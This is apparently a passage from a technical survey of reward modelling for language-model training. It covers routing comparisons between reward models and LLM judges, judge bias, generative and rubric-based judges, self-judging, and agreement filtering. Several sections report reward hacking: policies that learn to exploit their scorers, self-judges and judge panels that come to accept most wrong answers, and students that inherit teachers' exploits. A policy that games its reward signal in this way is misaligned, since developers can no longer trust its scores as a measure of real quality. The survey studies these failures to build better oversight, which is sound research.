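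*RewardUQ* calls a reward model's mistake confident when the model scores the worse response higher and the ranges around the two scores don't overlap. For example, the model might score the worse response at 1.1 ± 0.1 and the better one at 0.7 ± 0.2. A router that relied on these ranges would not send the comparison to the judge. The paper compared four ways of estimating such ranges and found that none was best across all models and datasets. In some cases, starting from a model already trained to score responses mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models also appeared to be more overconfident. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise found that existing estimates usually help identify reliable scores, but not consistently across datasets.

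Some routers miss few correctable mistakes because they escalate many pairs. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, reasoning could correct 1,523 of the fast verdicts on 14,632 pairs, and the router escalated 1,459 of these. It did not escalate another 150 wrong verdicts, but reasoning would not have corrected those.

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities a 14-billion-parameter model gives to "A" and "B" to decide whether the model should reconsider its verdict. The model keeps its first verdict only if the logarithm of their ratio is at least 5, which means the chosen letter has more than 99.3% of their combined probability. Even with this strict rule, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 81.1%, compared with 82.9% when the model always reconsidered and 76.8% when it never did.

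It is also unclear whether a separate judge is necessary. The 8B model in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* scored 87.9% on RM-Bench and 92.0% on RewardBench, compared with 81.9% and 91.6% for Xu and colleagues' router. But it started from a newer base model and was trained on about three times as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using one model instead of two.

### When the judge is wrong

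Xu and colleagues assume that the judge is reliable on the pairs it receives, but DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on about one in five hard RM-Bench pairs. A verdict that is right 78.9% of the time should count as $\log(0.789/0.211)$, or 1.32, rather than 2 or 4.60. In the three-response example, this would give A an advantage of −0.26, keeping it above B. The judge received each pair only once, so the router could not detect verdicts that depended on the order of the responses. A developer could reduce both problems by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and basing each verdict's weight on the judge's measured accuracy on similar pairs.

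Combining two scorers can correct a mistake that each makes alone. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (2026) describes a customer who asks whether a database will move to another machine but doesn't say which database, so the right response is to ask for its ID. A judge and a scorer that uses less compute each ranked a different wrong answer first, while a combination of the two ranked the request for the ID first. The researchers selected this single example, so it shows only that such a correction is possible.

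### Choosing comparisons for a biased judge

Routing changes the mix of comparisons the judge receives, which can expose a bias that earlier tests didn't detect. Suppose a judge's preference for the longer response is 10 percentage points too high on casual questions and 10 points too low on mathematics. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the judge looks unbiased about length. If the router then sends it 80% mathematics and 20% casual questions, the average error is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 points.

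Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take account of this when choosing which comparisons to label. Their method estimates human preferences and the judge's bias together. It looks for comparisons that can tell the two apart, and gives priority to the preferences that most affect the policy. In the simplest case, with one number for human preferences and one for the bias, the useful information is

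$$I_{\text{useful}} = I_{\text{human}} - \frac{I_{\text{shared}}^2}{I_{\text{bias}}}$$

Here $I_{\text{human}}$ is how much the labels would reveal about human preferences if the bias were known, $I_{\text{bias}}$ is how much they would reveal about the bias if human preferences were known, and $I_{\text{shared}}$ measures how easily the two can be confused in the labels. If these are 10, 4 and 6 for one set of comparisons, the useful information is 10 − 36/4 = 1. If they are 6, 4 and 1 for another set, it is 6 − 1/4 = 5.75. A method that ignored bias would pick the first set because its $I_{\text{human}}$ is higher, even though it reveals much less about human preferences.

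The researchers tested this on archived Chatbot Arena votes with 17 LLM judges. They measured regret, or how far the policy implied by the learned rewards falls short of one based on human votes. Average regret was 29.1% lower than with an otherwise identical method that ignored the judge's bias when selecting comparisons. The practical benefit is less clear, because accuracy at predicting human choices was 58.27% with the new method, 58.21% with the one that ignored bias and 58.22% with random selection. The researchers also fitted small reward models to existing data and did not train a language model.

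Learning the bias took 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels. In a simulation, the method that ignored bias did better than the bias-aware method when there was little historical data. The two were about equal when there was as much historical data as new data, and the bias-aware method did better when there was twice as much historical data as new data.

A judge's own comparisons cannot replace this human data. A judge may keep preferring one response because it is better or because the judge is biased, and more verdicts from the same judge will not reveal which. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that methods claiming to correct such a bias from judge labels alone actually rely on their starting assumptions. Position bias is an exception, because swapping the order of the responses reveals it.

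### What would change with a self-judge

If the policy judged the uncertain pairs itself, the developer would no longer need to run a second large model, but the labels could get worse. The router works because DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate than the reward model on those pairs, and a small policy often isn't. On general preferences, a good 8B reward model beat a judge of the same size by a wide margin.

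Sending pairs to the self-judge could also bring back self-confirmation. If more comparisons exceed the uncertainty threshold in later rounds, the self-judge will label a growing share of all comparisons. Some of the pairs it labels will be unfamiliar to the reward model because the policy has learned a new mistake, which the self-judge is likely to share. Using a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge would at least keep the judge from changing during the run.

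The router would need an estimate of the judge's uncertainty as well as the reward model's. Landesberg tested two such estimates for deciding which prompts to send to a more trusted scorer, when only a quarter could be sent. Routing by the gap between the judge's top two scores achieved only 5% of the possible gain, because those scores almost always tied. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence range around each score and sending the prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26%. The judge was still overconfident, since its ranges contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

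Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain comparisons to people and adding their labels to the reward model's training data. This looks like a safer use of the router in a self-judged loop, because the human labels would come from outside the policy and would cover the kinds of response the reward model is currently least certain about.

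## Training the judge on human preferences

A generative reward model is a single-scorer alternative to routing between an LLM judge and a reward model. It writes its judgment as text, like an LLM judge, but learns what counts as better from preference labels, like a reward model. The Qwen3 scorer that NVIDIA adopted after Nemotron-4 is one example.

### How a judge learns from labels

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the judge. The simpler one reads a prompt and two responses, then answers with a letter without reasoning first. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the letter that matches the label. If the model gives that letter a probability of 0.6, the loss is $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51. The model does not score the responses separately, so it does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption.

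The other version reasons before it answers. Preference datasets contain verdicts but no reasoning, so the judge has to supply its own:

1. The judge reads a labelled pair and writes several judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict.
2. A program checks each verdict against the label.
3. Judgments with the right verdict become chosen responses, and those with the wrong verdict become rejected ones.
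4. DPO trains the judge on these pairs.

This is the same DPO loss as before, applied to judgments instead of answers. Mahan and colleagues call the method STaR-DPO, after the Self-Taught Reasoner, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning. They also tested STaR-SFT, which fine-tunes the judge on only the correct judgments.

The human preference label can be used to check only the judge's verdict. Guessing between two responses gives the right verdict half the time, so many judgments with bad reasoning can end up among the chosen ones.

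### The same model as judge and reward model

Mahan and colleagues built every scorer in their comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the scorers on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs on general instructions, then tested them on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, which is out-of-distribution for these models. Each reasoning judge's verdict is the majority vote over 32 samples.

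| Scorer | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no reasoning | 52.25% | 60.60% |
| Untrained judge, with reasoning | 67.75% | 75.18% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 73–74% | below 78.9% |
| Trained judge, no reasoning | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Trained judge, with reasoning (STaR-DPO) | 73.9% | 81.9% |

On data similar to the training data, training added about six points, and trained judges and reward models performed almost equally well. On RewardBench, the trained judges scored higher than the reward models. The paper also reports a RewardBench score of 77.8% for the untrained judge, so the gain from STaR-DPO is between four and seven points.

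Reasoning itself contributed less than it appears to from the table. The two trained judges scored about equally on chat and reasoning questions, and STaR-DPO led mainly on safety. Voting also added 3.8 points on RewardBench. If it added as much to STaR-DPO's score, STaR-DPO would score about 78% with a single verdict, no better than the judge that answers without reasoning.

A second experiment, with training pairs from mathematics, code and logic, showed clearer differences between the scorers. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the reward models scored about 94% and STaR-DPO 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, the untrained judge 76.6%, and the Bradley–Terry model less than 50%. On the other RewardBench questions, the untrained judge scored highest, at 78.0% against 75.0% for STaR-DPO, so training on a narrow set of subjects made the judge slightly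 worse on other questions.

The paper's abstract reports an out-of-distribution advantage of 10 to 45% over Bradley–Terry models, and the top of that range probably depends on the reward model that did worse than guessing. A reward model that scores below 50% has learned something that misleads it on these pairs, perhaps a preference for certain formatting, since many RewardBench maths pairs differ in format. The failure is real, but it may be due as much to the one dataset and one benchmark used as to reward models in general.

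The experiment shows that a judge can learn a standard from labels. But UltraFeedback's labels also come from a language model, not from people, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the judge learned what people want.

The judge needs to train on its incorrect judgments as well as its correct ones. STaR-SFT, which imitates only correct judgments, scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, about the same as no training. The judge also does better when trained on its own reasoning. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning scored 70.5% on RewardBench, below the untrained judge, while one that started with GPT-4's reasoning and then switched to its own reached 78.3%.

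### Reasoning judges trained on human labels

In *Think-J* (2026), Huang, He and colleagues (a different team from the one behind LegalRewardBench) ran a similar comparison on human preferences. They first fine-tuned a judge on 707 difficult examples, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it on its own judgments, using either a DPO-based method or reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts. The table gives RewardBench scores after training on HelpSteer2's preferences.

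| Scorer | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no reasoning | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Judge trained on the 707 examples | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Think-J | 84.1 | 85.3 |

The trained judge beats the reward model by eight points on Qwen and by almost nothing on Llama. Most of the difference between these leads comes from the reward models. Trained on the same data, they scored 91.8 on reasoning questions when built on Llama and 61.4 when built on Qwen, although Qwen models are usually good at mathematics. With Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences, the judge's lead was 1.4 points on Llama and 3.0 on Qwen. The Think-J figures come from the better of the two training methods, which slightly inflates them.

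The better argument for these judges is that they need little training data. A 32-billion-parameter Think-J, trained on fewer than 10,000 examples, scored 79.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 68.3% for the Qwen model of the same size without this training. The Skywork-V2 reward models also resist style bias, but they were trained on 26 million preference pairs.

Most recent work either trains reasoning judges with reinforcement learning or has the judge write its grading criteria before it judges. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares several judges of the first kind, including JudgeLRM, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, with RubricRM, which takes the second approach.

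### When the better judge trains the worse policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy poorly predicts the quality of the policy it trains, and the same is true of reasoning judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares two kinds of judge by using them to train policies for creative writing. The researchers trained a 32B model on votes for Reddit stories and treated its preferences as ground truth. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Some judges reasoned before choosing a winner and learned through reinforcement learning, while others only named the winner and learned through supervised fine-tuning. Each judge labelled new pairs of responses for online DPO, which trains the policy on them immediately.

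The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But training with the answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as evaluated by the 32B model. At their peak, the policies trained with answer-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak (130 points on average, compared with 60).

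This result should be interpreted cautiously because the 32B model is itself an answer-only judge and may have some of the same tendencies as the judges it trained. The researchers used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the best outputs in two of the eight settings.

| Judges used in training (4B policy) | Win rate implied by the 32B model's Elo gap | Win rate from the other model |
|---|---|---|
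| 4B, answer-only against reasoning | 69% | 42.5% |
| 14B, answer-only against reasoning | 82% | 62.5% |

The second check used 40 prompts per setting, too few to determine which policy was better, but it suggests that part of the lead depends on who is judging. A policy could also get high ratings despite dull writing. In the 4B setting, 94% of the stories sampled from the policy trained with the answer-only judge opened with the same line.

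The two groups also differed in training method, and nobody rated the stories by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning harms a judge. It does give a developer a reason to try an answer-only judge, which needs less compute, before using reasoning on every pair. Increasing the judge's size seems a safer choice than adding reasoning, since the 14B answer-only judge gave the best results for a 4B policy.

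The study also supports Mahan and colleagues on learning from mistakes. Training a 4B reasoning judge to imitate only its correct judgments raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 60.7%. Reinforcement learning, which also uses the incorrect ones, raised accuracy to 83.2%.

### Criteria written for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. For a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler, it might award three points for asking for a repair by a certain date, two for saying when the boiler failed and one for politeness. If half-met criteria earn half the points, a letter that asks for the repair by Friday but is vague about when the boiler failed and rude in tone scores (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. The judge answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one, and a developer can see where the letter lost points.

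Preference labels can teach a model to write rubrics as well as apply them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, count a rubric as good if it helps the judge pick the preferred response. They train the rubric writer and the judge in turns, so that each stays fixed while the other learns. *CDRRM* (2026) also separates the two jobs, but trains its smaller models on rubrics and justifications from a larger teacher model.

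Some of these judges learn from other models instead of people. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models apply each rubric to a response, and the judge learns to reproduce their median score on each criterion. Taking the median removes one model's unusual scores but not mistakes the models share.

Rubrics can improve the policy. *Rubricon* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B twice with the same recipe, changing only the system that wrote the training rubrics. The policy trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored higher on HealthBench, a set of health questions, than the one trained with the strongest baseline's rubrics at every checkpoint tested. Experts wrote the test rubrics, which provides a useful outside check. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite applied the rubrics in both training and testing, so a policy could score higher by learning what that model accepts.

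A rubric also does not cover qualities its writer left out. The boiler letter could cite a made-up law and lose no points. Training against the rubric would not discourage this, however carefully the judge applied it.

### Judges trained without human labels

In Self-Rewarding Language Models, most of the improvement in judging came from human-ranked examples. Two later methods try to improve the judge without human rankings.

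In Meta-Rewarding, the model answers a prompt, grades its answers, then compares several of its gradings to decide which are better. These comparisons produce preference pairs for training the judge, in addition to the usual pairs for training the policy. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *URPO* that the aim is to keep the model's judging from lagging behind its writing. Meta-Rewarding scored about four points higher than Self-Rewarding on AlpacaEval 2.0, according to the published figures that Zhai and colleagues used for comparison.

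The extra layer adds no outside information. It may catch a careless grading, such as one that ignores part of the question. But a model that treats the medicine as safe in pregnancy will probably also choose the grading that marks down the warning.

Self-Taught Evaluators (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) labels each pair of answers according to how the pair was constructed. A model answers a user's instruction, then writes a similar but different instruction and answers that one well. If the user asks how to freeze soup, the second answer might explain how to reheat frozen soup. The first answer should win because the second, though fluent and well organised, doesn't answer the user's question. The judge then writes 15 judgments of each pair, and one with the correct verdict goes into its training data. Each round of training restarts from the original model, so errors in the weights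 do not accumulate.

Five rounds of training on constructed preference pairs raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's RewardBench score from 75.4 to 88.3. The same kind of judge reached 85.6 when trained on HelpSteer2's human labels instead. A standard reward model trained on those labels scored 88.8, slightly higher than both judges.

The gains were much smaller where people's own choices were the test.

| Test | Untrained judge | After five rounds |
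|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 88.3 |
| HelpSteer2, average of both orders | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| MT-Bench, agreement with people | 77.8 | 78.9 |

Chat-Hard probably measures what a judge learns from the constructed pairs, which is to notice when a polished answer doesn't address the prompt. Those pairs contain little information about which of two relevant answers people would prefer, which is what a judge usually has to decide when it compares two samples from one policy.

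Wang and colleagues also trained their judge to imitate only correct judgments, an approach that barely helped the 8B and 4B judges. But their judge was much larger, and their pairs had a clear winner, so more of its correct verdicts may have come from sound reasoning. Either difference could explain their better result.

This method is safer than ordinary self-judging because the judge does not decide which answer wins. The labels can still be wrong, since nobody checks that the first answer is good, but the errors do not come from the judge's own preferences.

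### One model as policy and judge

URPO trains the policy and the judge together, in one model. Each training batch can contain three kinds of task:

- **Problems with known answers.** A program checks the model's solution.
- **Preference data.** The model scores several responses to a prompt, and its reward is Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement that CREAM uses, between its ranking and the labelled one.
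- **Open-ended instructions.** The model writes eight responses, scores them all in one prompt, and uses its own scores as the rewards.

The first 100 steps leave out the open-ended instructions, so the model gets some practice at judging before it has to judge itself.

Lu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and reported a RewardBench score of 85.15, compared with 83.55 for a separately trained generative reward model. The fuller results change how to interpret that comparison.

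| Scorer | Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | 57.22 |
| Separate scalar reward model | Preferences | 79.68 |
| Separate generative reward model | Preferences | 83.55 |
| Joint model | Preferences, problems | 85.15 |
| Joint model | Preferences, self-scored instructions | 84.70 |
| Joint model | Problems, self-scored instructions | 62.39 |

The model that scored 85.15 never rewarded its own open-ended answers. It beat the separate reward model, but it had also trained on maths and coding problems that the separate model had not. A separate judge might improve just as much if trained on the same problems, and Lu and colleagues recommend trying this. In the last row, the model trained without preference data remained a poor judge, which shows how much the method relies on outside labels.

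Self-scoring did make a better policy. The model trained on a mixture of all three tasks scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 42.24 for a policy trained with the separate generative reward model. With each of four starting models, the joint method led by 2.5 to 5.3 points. The headline judging score of 85.15 came from a different model, which scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval.

When one model does both jobs, the developer runs one training job and keeps one model in memory. Practice at solving problems can also improve judging, and the judge can improve along with the policy. But the judge is less independent, because it shares the policy's weights and changes at every step. Self-judging collapsed under these conditions in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Separately labeled preference data keeps correcting the judge, but rewards that the judge gave itself change the same weights.

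Those corrections may also become less useful during a long training run, because the preference data contains other models' responses. New labels on the policy's own responses would help, as they would with an ordinary reward model.

Freezing a judge does not correct its errors. In *RLVP* (2026), a model checked records of its own attempts at multi-step tasks for broken rules. On tasks where every attempt failed, penalties from a simple program improved the policy in every run, while penalties from the self-critic had no effect, even though it caught every violation. A frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way. The cause was false alarms on about 6% of the steps it should have passed, rather than the critic's changing weights.

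### What recent training recipes use

Most published recipes from 2025 and 2026 use a program to score answers whenever a program can check them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks first, then on software engineering, and then on preferences. The recipes differ more in how they score answers that a program can't check.

NVIDIA keeps the judge separate from the policy. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes training its Qwen3 judge with reinforcement learning and adding synthetic safety data to the human preferences. The paper says such judges are used because they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, which should leave the policy fewer errors to exploit. The later recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares every pair of responses instead of arranging them in a ring, using more comparisons to get a better signal, and gives a bonus to concise answers that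 are good enough.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons by having its generative reward model compare each response with one fixed reference answer. This probably works less well later in training, when nearly every response beats the reference and win rates no longer distinguish between them. The reward model also lowers its confidence in overlong answers. A separate rubric judge grades research reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied.

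*GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, and describes trade-offs consistent with the evidence here. Rules are precise but cover little. Outcome reward models produce steady scores efficiently, but a policy can exploit them through superficial patterns. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. *GLM-5* also uses expert human answers as examples of style, because training on model-written answers alone tended to make the writing wordy and formulaic.

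*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) comes closest to using a single model as both policy and judge. DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and had the policy grade its own work against rubrics, using reinforcement learning to improve both the work and the grading. The developers credit this with robust scoring and better performance from very few human annotations, but their description includes no measurements that separate the effect of joint training from that of the rubrics.

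In several of these recipes, the scorer does not train the final model directly. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, then trains one student to match their output probabilities on text that the student writes. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar last step for the Super model, and GLM-5's final stage uses earlier versions of the model as teachers. This may limit how far the student drifts towards outputs that a scorer overrates, since the student is trained to match its teachers rather than to maximize the score. But if a teacher has already learned to exploit its scorer, the student will learn the same behavior.

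## When the scorers agree, and when they are wrong together

Routing gives each comparison to one scorer. A developer can instead have both scorers rate every response, then either average their scores or keep only the preference pairs they agree on. Both methods work best when the two scorers make different mistakes, but the evidence suggests the scorers often make the same ones.

### Averaging scores on different scales

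A judge's five-point scale and a reward model's scores have different units, so a plain average gives more weight to whichever scorer's scores vary more. In the four-response example from the first section, the averages put D first and A last. If the reward model's scores were multiplied by three, its ranking would stay the same, but C would have the lowest average (1.4, against 1.8 for A) and become the rejected response.

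One fix is to standardise each scorer's ratings within a prompt, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This gives the scorers equal influence but can magnify trivial differences. For example, rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get the same standardised scores as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

It is usually better to convert both scorers' outputs into preference probabilities. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes how to do this, using the judge's probabilities for its two possible answers and the Bradley–Terry formula for the reward model. Suppose the judge prefers D to B with probability 0.70. The reward model scores B 0.2 higher, which gives D a probability of 0.45. The average is 0.575, so D wins narrowly, and a loss such as PSO would give the pair little weight.

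Two probabilities can still differ in reliability. Zhai and colleagues found that their judge's raw probabilities were too close to 0.5, so averaging them with a reward model's would give the judge too little influence. Before averaging, a developer could use human-labelled pairs to correct both scorers' probabilities.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement filtering avoids the scaling problem because it needs only each scorer's choice of winner. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of pairs and a reward model on 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 60% of pairs (0.75 × 0.80) and both are wrong on 5% (0.25 × 0.20). They therefore agree on 65% of pairs, and 60/65, or 92%, of those labels are right.

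In general, if the judge's accuracy is $a$, the reward model's is $b$ and both are wrong on a share $w$ of pairs, then

$$\text{share kept} = a + b - 1 + 2w, \qquad \text{accuracy of kept labels} = \frac{a + b - 1 + w}{a + b - 1 + 2w}$$

The table keeps the accuracies at 75% and 80% and changes only how often both scorers are wrong.

| Both wrong | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
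| 5% (independent errors) | 65% | 92% |
| 10% | 75% | 87% |
| 15% | 85% | 82% |
| 20% (the judge shares every reward-model error) | 95% | 79% |

When the filter discards 15% of the pairs, it raises label accuracy by about two points over the reward model alone. When it discards more than about 18%, the remaining labels are less accurate than the reward model's own, because the reward model labeled most of the discarded pairs correctly.

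High agreement can therefore be a bad sign. If two scorers with these accuracies agree on 85% of pairs, they must both be wrong on 15%. A developer can calculate this shared error rate from the agreement rate and the two accuracies, provided all three are measured on the current policy's responses.

### The hard pairs

Two scorers can share errors without sharing a bias, because some pairs are difficult for both. Suppose both scorers are right 95% of the time on the easy half of the pairs, while on the hard half the judge is right 55% of the time and the reward model 65%. Their overall accuracies are 75% and 80%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 8% of all pairs, compared with 5% if their errors were independent across all pairs. If only the pairs they agree on are kept, the accuracy of the labels is 89% rather than 92%.

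The filter keeps 91% of the easy pairs but only 52% of the hard ones, and only 69% of the labels on the hard pairs it keeps are correct. It therefore removes many of the comparisons the policy could learn most from, and the labels on the hard pairs that remain are much less reliable than the labels overall.

A small test in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, shows a similar pattern with three LLM judges. Human annotators reached a consensus on 31 of 50 pairs where the judges were unanimous, but on only 19 of 50 where the judges split. When the annotators reached a consensus, unanimous judges matched it 77.4% of the time and split judges 57.9%. The samples are too small to measure the difference well, but people also seem to find the discarded split pairs harder.

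### Tests of agreement filtering

Few studies combine a scalar reward model with an LLM judge in this way. SCIR's agreement filter made labels more accurate, but both of its scorers came from the policy.

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the combination on a policy. They used an 8B reward model to check UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores, and removed the pairs on which the two disagreed, about a quarter of the dataset. Running DPO on the filtered version instead of the full one raised the average over 14 benchmarks from 51.39 to 52.85 for a Llama model and from 58.39 to 59.04 for a Qwen model. The gains are small, but they probably don't come from satisfying an LLM judge, because most of the benchmarks have checkable answers. Filtering four other preference datasets the same way also helped both models, by 0.5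 to 1.5 points. All five datasets were fixed, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit lasts over several rounds of self-improvement.

Djuhera and colleagues also built a mixture from all five datasets, keeping only pairs with a well-written prompt and agreement from the reward model. Reasoning tasks made up 5.8% of the mixture, compared with 19.0% of the best original dataset. The prompt-quality rule may explain part of this drop. After adding more mathematics and code, they restored 3,000 reasoning and information-seeking pairs, and the Llama model's average rose from 55.36 to 56.04. A developer who filters by agreement should therefore check which kinds of task remain.

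The largest filter of this kind produced the Skywork-V2 reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind RM-Bench, trained a "gold" reward model only on labels that people had verified. They kept a pair if its original label matched the choice of the gold model and of either a group of LLM judges or a second reward model. To test the filter, they checked whether people agreed with the labels it kept.

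| Reward models used to filter | People agreed with the kept labels |
|---|---|
| Older Skywork model built on Llama | 69% |
| Older Skywork model built on Gemma | 72% |
| Both older models | 71% |
| Second reward model | 78% |
| Gold reward model | 84% |
| Second and gold reward models | 86% |

Combining the two older models added nothing, which suggests they shared most of their mistakes. The newer pair did better mainly because the gold model was accurate; adding the second model raised agreement by only two points.

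In another experiment, Liu and colleagues combined a reward model with LLM judges. The reward model approved the labels it agreed with, and the judges decided the rest without human examples. After eight rounds of data collection, a reward model trained on the filtered data averaged 74.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 72.2 without filtering and 79.0 when human labels guided the process. They trained reward models rather than a policy, but the results suggest that the human labels mattered more than having two kinds of scorer.

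### Removing a pair or trusting one scorer

When the scorers disagree on a pair, a developer could keep it and trust the more accurate scorer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that a reward model and an LLM judge ranked responses differently on 10,000 prompts, and that training on the reward model's selections produced a better policy.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared removing suspicious pairs with swapping their labels. They found the pairs with either GPT-4o or a vote of six reward models, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO. Removal usually worked better. On a safety dataset, removing the pairs that most of the reward models voted against raised the policy's average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, while swapping their labels lowered it to 3.2. Many of the suspicious pairs had vague prompts or two bad responses, and when both responses are harmful, swapping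 the label still trains the policy to write one of them.

Swapping worked in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where people agreed with 92% of the swaps. It seems safe only when the scorers are that accurate.

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets Yeh and Li tested. But those rewards came from another reward model, whose preferences may overlap with those of the six used for the vote. When GPT-4o compared the policies' responses, the method came first on only one dataset. Another method ranked pairs by the gap between the two responses' rewards, and using it to remove anywhere from 10% to 40% of UltraFeedback lowered the average reward.

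### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate judges may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

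*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which are closer to reward models. A decision model reads a response and a list of criteria and outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers, without writing any text. The study tested two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments with human labels.

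| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeated its most confident errors | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Sending the decision model's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. This gain was much smaller than expected from combining a fast scorer with a slower one.

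Some of these shared errors may not be errors. The human raters had their own instructions, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that rating conventions missing from the models' criteria could make all the models differ from people in the same way. The models also graded individual criteria instead of choosing between two responses. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a scorer is independent of the others because it outputs numbers instead of text.

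Reward models and judges differ in some of their biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, flattery misled LLM judges but not reward models, while vagueness misled both. An agreement filter would therefore remove many of the pairs affected by flattery but keep many of those affected by vagueness.

### Training against a panel of judges

Training can make shared mistakes more common. In Zhou's self-judging experiment on school mathematics, the judge ended up accepting 94% of the policy's answers when only about 20% were right. Zhou measured this with a hidden-answer audit, comparing the verdicts with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

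Zhou then asked whether judges from other model families would catch the mistakes. The table shows how many of the policy's wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

After training, the panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. The 55% figure comes from the run with the smallest effect, and the average over three runs was 65%.

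Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. The share accepted by a larger Qwen model that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the policy had learned more than the quirks of those three judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes a similar result, in which several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, but accuracy still collapsed late in training as the reward kept rising.

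A panel's acceptance rate, like a self-judge's, can exceed the policy's true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. In Zhou's main experiment, the self-judge's acceptance rate exceeded true accuracy by 73.5 points, close to the limit of 79.1. Shared mistakes therefore matter most on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

Zhou gives a mathematical reason why the panel failed. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. A voting rule is monotone if an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Majority rule, unanimity and any average with positive weights are all monotone. Under such a rule, an answer that looks more plausible is at least as likely to pass as one that looks less plausible, regardless of which is correct.

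For example, suppose three judges score a policy's wrong answers. Half of these answers look plausible, and each judge accepts them 90% of the time. The other half look implausible, and each judge accepts them 10% of the time. Within each half, the judges' errors are independent. The last column shows what happens if training makes every wrong answer look plausible.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted at first | Wrong answers accepted after training |
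|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 97% |
| All three must accept | 36.5% | 73% |

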